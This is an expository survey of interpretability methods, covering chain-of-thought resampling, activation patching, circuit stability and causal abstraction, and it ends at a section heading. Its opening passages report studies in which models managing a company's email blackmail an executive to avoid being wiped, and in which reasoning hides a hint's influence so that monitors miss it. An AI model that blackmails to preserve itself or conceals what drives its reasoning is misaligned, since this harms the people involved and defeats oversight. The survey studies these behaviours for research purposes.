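*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones. In its scenario, an AI system managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The team tried to discourage this by adding sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten, or copied from other models or a different run of the same model, had little effect on the blackmail rate. The effects were much larger when the team drew many possible next sentences from the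 model and picked ones with the intended meaning. Some of these sentences reduced blackmail to zero.

This is probably because the handwritten sentences did not fit the context. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" was inserted after a factual remark about who could start the wipe, where there was nothing to doubt, and the model carried on as before. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" followed a far-fetched idea about getting hold of a passcode, and the model dropped the idea. Both edits are real interventions, but the handwritten one measures the effect of a sentence the model would hardly ever write at that point. A researcher who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence on the decision.

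This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the edit as foreign. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models were only slightly able to detect such changes. Handwritten edits do sometimes work. In maths problems, the model ignored 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of resampled ones, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

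Resampling can also test a reason that a model gives for its own misconduct. Models in the blackmail scenario wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might take as the motive. A model may repeat an idea after someone removes it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as shifting a 50-50 split between two outcomes by 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

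The result for plans is partly a product of the method. To measure the effect of an idea's absence, the team used only runs in which nothing similar appeared later, and a run that never contains a plan for blackmail will rarely end in blackmail. The same selection should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of statements about survival, so their small effect is more convincing. It shows that writing such statements hardly matters in this scenario, but the model could still have an unstated tendency to preserve itself.

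Reasoning can also carry an influence that it never mentions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that when reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning rely on a hint, they say so less than 20% of the time. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had biased many small steps and that a monitor looking for one false statement would miss the bias.

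However, all 40 pieces of reasoning had ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that reached B without a hint would probably also lead another run towards B. Copying such reasoning for comparison would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The hint's influence is clearer in another of their findings. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

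Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. They gave a small model the same résumé under different names and asked each time whether to interview the candidate. Differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap between its decisions for a name typical of Black women and one typical of White men. That figure comes from a regression without resampling, so some of those sentences may merely have accompanied a decision the model was already likely to make.

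## Finding which internal parts carry an effect

Changing one word of a prompt can show that the word affects the answer, but not how. A model computes a very large number of activations between the prompt and the answer, and most of them may play no part in the effect. To find the ones that carry it, researchers use causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect by the paths it takes.

### Direct and indirect effects

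Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To measure the indirect effect on one patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug but give the patient exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Nobody can observe that amount in a patient who doesn't get the drug. In a language model, a researcher can run the model on two prompts, record the mediator's value in one run, and write it into the other.

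In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated parts of a language model as mediators, like the aspirin in Pearl's drug example. Most language models are transformers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Every part adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later parts read.

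The team studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through a given neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". In a similar test, altering 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as altering all of them.

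Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same idea to look for facts. They gave a larger version of GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which made "Seattle" less likely. They then ran the noisy prompt again with one internal state restored to its original value. The state's indirect effect is

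P(Seattle, with noise and the state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

### Restoring a part and spoiling it

This procedure is a form of activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the same two prompts as Joshi and colleagues, about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt and the Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one. The researcher also needs a single number to describe the output. A common choice is the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome".

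Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome". On the corrupted prompt it is −2, which makes "Rome" about 7 times as probable as "Paris". The researcher picks one attention head and runs each prompt again with the head's activation from the other run:

| | Head's activation from the clean run | Head's activation from the corrupted run |
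|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | −2 |

Write Y(x, m) for the output when the prompt is x and the head's activation is m, M(x) for the activation the head has on the clean prompt, and M(x′) for the one it has on the corrupted prompt. There are two ways to measure the indirect effect:

Restoring the head: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′)) = 1 − (−2) = 3

Spoiling the head: Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5

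The gap between the two prompts is 6 points, so restoring the head recovers half of it, while spoiling the head loses only 8%. Some papers use "natural indirect effect" for the effect of restoring the head and others for the effect of spoiling it, so a reader has to check which prompt the model was running.

The head is therefore sufficient to restore half the effect, but it is hardly necessary. A backup would explain this, as in the earlier case of two parts that could each trigger a refusal. Here the backup would be a second head that also carries the city and keeps the answer at "Paris" when someone spoils the first. The 3 matters most for steering the model through this head, and the 0.5 matters for removing a behaviour by disabling the head.

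*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between the two numbers, here 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, is an interaction effect. It measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is negative when the rest of the model makes the head less important, and positive when the head depends on the rest of the model to have an effect.

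### Backup heads in a well-studied circuit

Both signs occur in the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that one name appears twice, others use this to suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

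Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested each head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using corrupted prompts in which no name appears twice. Restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.6, more than restoring any other head, but spoiling it lowered the logit difference by only 0.3, which ranked it twelfth among the heads.

Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers spoiled them, but restoring them had almost no effect, and only one stayed in the top 26. These heads supply information that other heads need, and restoring one does little while the others still have activations from a prompt without a repeated name. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss either the strongest name mover's importance or most of the heads it depends on.

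The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely the two tests agree. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings from restoring and spoiling had a correlation of 0.92. When it had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51, and 0.15 in the next larger GPT-2. But swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so the results leave out some of the heads that detect repetition.

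Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling the name movers as a group and looking for heads that took over. In the later study, spoiling one of these backups lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 when the name movers were disabled. However, for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the effect was about the same in both conditions. So a small effect from spoiling a head is weak evidence that any particular group of heads is covering for it.

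Finding every backup would require testing combinations of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 487,000 groups of three, and larger models have far more. Adding up the effects of single heads cannot replace these tests. Spoiling the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but spoiling all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is working but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is not working.

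### Activations the model never produces by itself

A patch combines activations from different runs and may create a combination that no prompt would produce. Suppose two numbers in a layer always form a point within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). If one run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), taking the first number from the first run and the second number from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods can produce activations unlike those the model normally produces.

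In the researchers' smallest example, a network sorts inputs into class A or class B by adding up the activity of three units, and a positive total means A. They try to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the two classes to the previous layer's activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
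| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch appears to work in both cases, but in the first it works through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. That result therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. A patch can also seem harmless on the prompts a researcher tries but change the behaviour on others. Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless, because later layers may ignore the unusual part.

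To keep patched activations close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train a method that learns which directions in the activations to exchange. Researchers use such methods to test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that represent the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

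The penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and doesn't guarantee that unused pathways stay inactive. It also has nothing to adjust when a researcher swaps a whole head's activation. Another weakness is that an average of natural activations may be unnatural. In the example above, the average of the two A inputs gives a total of zero, so the network would not classify it as an A. A more direct safeguard is to check which units a patch activates and whether those units are ever active on ordinary prompts.

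### Gradient shortcuts

A circuit consists of connections, or edges, as well as parts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each of them on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. The estimate is

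effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

This assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. The logit difference rises by 4 as the number goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat, so the true effect is 4. But the gradient is 0 at the clean prompt, which gives an estimate of 0, and 4 at the corrupted prompt, which gives an estimate of 12.

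EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which requires a further calculation for each point. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3, and the gradient is 4 until the activation reaches 1 and 0 afterwards. If the activation rises steadily, the average gradient is 4/3, and multiplying by the total change of 3 gives the correct effect, 4. If the activation reaches 1 only at the halfway point, the average gradient is 2 and the estimate is 6. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) corrects this error by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation over that step, which gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 4.

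*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using a shortcut to find promising candidates and exact patching to confirm them. The exact test rules out edges whose estimates were too high, but it cannot recover an important edge that the shortcut scored at zero, because nobody will test that edge. Exact patching of one edge at a time also misses backups, so the confirmed list may still be incomplete.

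### How much the resulting circuits vary

To find a circuit, researchers average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. They test the circuit by giving all the other edges their activations from the corrupted prompt. If the full model scores 4, the fully corrupted model scores −2, and the circuit scores 3.4, the circuit recovers 5.4 of the 6 points, so its faithfulness is 0.9.

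Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that such a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and that papers seldom report how uncertain it is. They first measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. For an edge with an average effect of 0.10, the exact measurements would usually lie between 0.05 and 0.15, while EAP scores would often be near zero or above 0.20.

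Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation by a factor of ten. But the search then applies a cutoff, and edges close to it can still move in or out of the circuit when their averages change slightly.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all, and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges.

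The average covers very different cases. The table gives the Jaccard index for each model and task and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's. The tasks are naming a year later than the one in the prompt, completing the sentences about Mary and John, and making a verb agree with its subject.

| Model | Later year | Names | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
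| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 (11%) | 1.00 (8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.66 (80%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.34 (69%) | 0.69 (75%) |

In four of the eight cases, the circuits disagree with the model on roughly two thirds or more of the prompts, so they would be poor explanations even if they were stable. The later-year task is more worrying because the circuits reproduce most of the model's answers but overlap by less than half.

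The circuit found depends on the method's settings as well as the data. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one comparison changed both how an edge's scores were combined across prompts and which activations were used as replacements. The new circuit and the reference circuit had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet their error rates were almost the same, at 20% and 19%. Both changes were needed to produce this result. When only the replacement activations differed, the index was 0.571, and all 16 edges of the smaller circuit were also in the larger one.

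Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one combination of model and task, GPT-2 small on verb agreement, meets this threshold. They also propose replacing the single circuit with a probability distribution over circuits, which the bootstrap already approximates. Across 330 circuits found with varying settings for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, 464 different edges appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

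The evidence comes from models with at most about a billion parameters and from three simple tasks with clear rules. The exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small on two of the tasks, and the searches all used EAP or a variant of it. Some of the instability may come from noise that better methods would remove. Wu and colleagues report that when they draw new prompts, the circuits found by their corrected version of EAP-IG overlap at least as much as those found by the original.

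### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of tokens, then its beginning again, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference, since they found one in small models that the team had trained to use two separate rules.

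A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter model using a mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box. A circuit found on either task alone failed on the other, with a faithfulness of −0.17 or 0.12. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks.

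Single tasks showed some of the same diversity. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven, neither did.

Two circuits may share few edges because the model has several equivalent routes or because it processes the prompts differently, and the Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test. A circuit that falls below the 0.8 threshold but passes this test may still be a good account of what the model computes, though not of which edges are necessary.

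### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps only the stable part of a circuit. The method deletes each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability p, searches for a circuit using the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, for example 95%. If it is absent from more than that share, the method rules it out. If neither condition holds, the method leaves the edge undecided and excludes it from the final circuit.

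The random deletions make a guarantee possible. Suppose somebody replaces r of the prompts. With probability pʳ, a round of deletions removes all of the replaced prompts, and the search then runs on the same data as it would have before. The share of rounds that include a given edge can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. The edge keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, so the number of replacements it can withstand is

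r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed prompt. Covering 59 changes with the same τ would require deleting about 99% of the prompts in each round, which is practical only with a large dataset. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the 1,000 rounds are a sample.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits solved the names task and the later-year task as accurately as ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with 58% and 75% fewer edges respectively. On a harder version of the names task, with prompts unlike those used in the search, the certified circuits were 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones. Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each task and reported the best combination, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Because the program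 reuses earlier calculations, the 1,000 rounds take only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the settings, such as switching between the two that gave Méloux and colleagues results with three edges in common. An edge can also be important without being stable. If two edges do the same job and the search picks one at random, each appears in about half of the rounds. The method then leaves out both, even if the model needs at least one.

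## Testing whether a model carries out a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what they compute. To test a claim about the computation, researchers write a simple algorithm with a few variables and look for activations that play the same roles as those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations in the model.

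Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher suspects that it stores the sum of the first two before adding the third. On the input 1, 2, 3 the stored sum would be 3, and on 4, 5, 6 it would be 9. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, then replaces the activations thought to hold the sum in the 1, 2, 3 run with those from the 4, 5, 6 run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. This test, called an interchange intervention, works like activation patching, except that the researcher uses the proposed algorithm to work out the expected output in advance.

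An output of 12 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because each number in 4, 5, 6 is three more than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3, so moving any two of them gives 12. An introduction to the method by the Stanford AI Lab uses 1, 3, 5 instead, so each pair gives a different output, but this choice produces a different coincidence.

| What the copied activations hold | New output for 1, 2, 3 | New output for 1, 3, 5 |
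|---|---|---|
| The first number | 9 | 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 14 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 15 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly because it reaches its answers in some other way. Developers can also train the network on these swaps, using the algorithm's answers as the correct ones, until the network follows the algorithm.

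A swap can also pass the test without having any effect. If both inputs have the same value of the variable, the algorithm predicts no change in the output, so copying irrelevant activations passes. Whether an accuracy of 60% is good evidence for the algorithm depends on what an ineffective swap would have scored.

### Learning which activations to swap

A network rarely keeps a variable in a neuron of its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the sum of the first two numbers lies along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), while the third number lies along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The activations are (4.2, 0.6) for 1, 2, 3 and (10.2, 3.6) for 4, 5, 6. If later layers add the two stored values, copying the first neuron alone gives an output of 14.4, and copying the second alone gives 6.6. To swap only the sum, the researcher changes the activations h along r and leaves the rest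 alone:

h_new = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) r.

The base run receives the change and the source run supplies it. Their values along r are 3 and 9 respectively, so the new base activations are (4.2, 0.6) + (9 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.8, 5.4). These represent a sum of 9 and a third number of 3, which add up to 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions. It starts from random perpendicular directions, performs the swap on many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make the algorithm's predicted answers more probable. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of directions beforehand, so DAS can only test hypotheses the researcher already has.

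In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied DAS to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They searched for a 256-dimensional subspace at each of the 12 layers. They could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not reached the third number when it processes the second.

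They could also swap the full sum perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the model had not added anything, because moving all three numbers has the same effect on the answer as moving their total. For the same reason, a successful swap of X + Y does not show that the model has added X and Y. It is better evidence if they can no longer swap X alone, although the search may have missed the right directions.

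### Different algorithms on different inputs

If 70% of swaps give the predicted answer, the algorithm might describe the model well on most inputs, or it might be misleading on all inputs. Pîslar and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. For instance, a model might add X and Y first when X is small, but Y and Z first when X is larger.

The method tests every pair of inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, it builds a group of inputs, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often and adding more while the accuracy within the group stays above a chosen threshold. It then assigns the largest group to its algorithm and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no algorithm are assigned to a trivial one, in which the model is only assumed to store the answer. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the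 share of inputs assigned to nontrivial algorithms. Raising the threshold makes the hypothesis more accurate but usually weaker.

The second task was to evaluate 64 logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". GPT-2 could evaluate this formula from the inside out or use De Morgan's laws to rewrite it as "X or not Y". With a threshold of 100% at layer 10, one combination of two algorithms covered 88% of the formulas, while each algorithm alone covered less than half. Another combination covered 75%, compared with at most 50% for each of its algorithms alone.

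These figures need a baseline because the variables in this task have only two values. If all the formulas in a group have the same value, the algorithm predicts that swaps within the group change nothing, so a swap that has no effect on the model passes every time. Half of the 64 formulas share a value, so ineffective swaps could cover 50% of the formulas with one algorithm. A second algorithm could cover half of the rest, bringing the total to 75%. The 88% result beats this baseline, but the 75% result only equals it. The problem is smaller for the addition task, where no more than 100 of the 1,000 inputs have the same X + Y.

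### Ranking the methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of locating variables by testing them on the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs. It uses deliberately chosen pairs because careless sampling can leave out the most informative ones. One task uses questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four options labelled A to D. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option in the source question is second and has the letter R. Moving the position from the source question to the original should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original, while moving the letter should make it answer R.

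DAS performed better overall than swapping the whole activation vector or learning which neurons, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features to swap. Autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, although researchers had designed them to separate concepts. DAS had an advantage because only it could use the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions, while the other methods were limited to existing components.

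A competition in 2025 changed the top of the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team extended DAS in two ways, both of which pass the activations through non-linear functions. The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows are the extensions.

| Method | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carried one in addition |
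|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
| Whole activation vector | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | not reported | 70% (79%) | 53% (65%) |
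| DAS with a small extra network | 81% (94%) | 70% (78%) | not reported |

The gain on countries is large, especially since an ineffective swap would score about 50% on that task. The gain on multiple choice is small, and there is none on the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, so more controls are needed before treating these scores as progress in understanding Llama.

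MFA, a newer method that describes activations by regions as well as directions, learns its components without using the proposed algorithm. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports in one passage that MFA surpasses supervised methods such as DAS at locating variables, and in another that it is often competitive with them. The tests covered only the multiple-choice and city tasks and used the benchmark's validation data, so they don't establish how the best methods rank.

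The carried one is the benchmark's hardest variable. In 27 + 64, the units add to 11, so one ten carries to the tens digit. If the swap replaces this carry with "no carry" from another sum, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. A swap that had no effect would pass about a quarter of the benchmark's tests of this variable. Llama's scores are above that, but Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success. They suggest that the model may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly.

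### A proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A researcher could use any reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn the activations into new coordinates, then swap one coordinate and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions.

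| Condition | Why they consider it reasonable |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered one by one | This is true of texts |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | It almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding, and approximately holds in practice |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | It can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output |
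| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | Modern networks are very large |
| The network solves the task | Few people would try to explain a network that fails |

In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm's intermediate values. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations at a layer identify the input, and a complicated enough map can use them to look up any fact about it. For the input 4, 5, 6, the map puts 4 + 5 = 9 in one coordinate and enough information about the input in the others. After the swap, the coordinates hold 9 and a record of the input 1, 2, 3. The third condition guarantees that some activations make the later layers output 12, and the reverse map turns this combination into those activations. The network may never have added 4 and 5. With a different map, the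 test would support just as perfectly the claim that the network adds the last two numbers first.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on completing sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task.

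With randomly initialised weights, all four models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task and so fail the fifth condition. The map had learned to detect the order of the names and produce activations that lead to the predicted name.

More powerful maps can also hide real differences between layers. A small network had learned to judge whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. Linear maps could locate the two comparisons in the network's early layers but did much worse in the third, as in Geiger and colleagues' original work. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly at every layer, so they didn't show where the network made the comparisons.

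If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that the model stores non-linearly, but if they allow unrestricted maps, they will find variables that the model does not have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### What the proposed safeguards restore

If the maps must be linear, a proposed algorithm can fail the test again, as the low scores for the carried 1 show. Linear maps may miss few of the variables that models use. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. However, most searches had used linear maps, which would have missed such a variable.

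But linear maps can also find variables that a model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false grammatical rule by which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". Suppose a model has a neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no connections to later layers. Another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so both have a value of −0.5 along this second direction.

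Written as (gender, verb), the activations are (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". Replacing the "man" run's value along the diagonal between the two directions with the value from the "woman" run adds (1, 1) to the "man" activations. The result is (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The swap transfers the gender difference from the unused neuron to the verb direction. This makes the false rule appear correct, although gender never affects the verb when the model runs normally.

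Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. The rotations that DAS uses can also do this under stricter conditions. They found the false gender rule in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two dimensions.

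The same kind of map also seemed to solve the benchmark's hardest problem. In Llama-3.1 8B, it controlled the carried 1 far more reliably than a rotation could. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The team acknowledges that other parts of the model may have compensated. A stronger reason for doubt is that the team could also train the map to use the carry signal to change sums by amounts other than ten, changes that have nothing to do with carrying.

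They also propose recognising a parasite by moving the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the output at each. For genuine subject-verb agreement, ordinary singular sentences already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural ones. For the carried 1 in addition, ordinary sums with and without a carry all lay in a region where the answer did not change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. High accuracy was supposed to show that the model uses the variable on ordinary inputs, and this check partly restores that evidence.

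Comparing the model with a random network measures how much the map can achieve by itself. On the sentences about two people, this comparison shows that a perfect score with a powerful map is not evidence of what the model learned in training. The comparison is not a reliable measure of fit, since the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before. A parasite feature might also pass, because it can exploit directions for gender and number that only a trained model has. A stricter control is to keep the trained model and search for an algorithm known to be false, such as the gender rule. If the false algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for either algorithm.

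Testing on new inputs guards against memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. An ordinary split into training and test sentences had not exposed the problem, because the same names appeared in both. However, new names would not expose a map that relies on a different feature from the proposed one. For example, a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects may also work on subjects that were not in the training sentences.

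The remaining safeguard is to consider the map's complexity as well as its accuracy. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. This roughly followed the model's progress on the task. As training proceeded, simpler maps could find and change the order of the names, so the simplest map that works is informative even when the most powerful one is not.

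This cannot determine how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers who train probes have faced the same question for years without settling it. One of their proposals is to penalise a probe by the length of its shortest description. For alignment maps, this penalty amounts to a Bayesian prior that halves with every additional bit, so a complicated map has to predict many more swaps correctly to have the higher posterior probability. But the length depends on the language used for the description. A language in which rotations have short descriptions favours linear maps before any swaps are tested, even though the researcher is partly trying to find out whether models store their variables linearly.

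## Tracing a behaviour to the training data

Patching can show how a trained model produces an answer, but not why training led it to answer that way. A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering its users needs to know which training data to change.

### The effect of leaving data out

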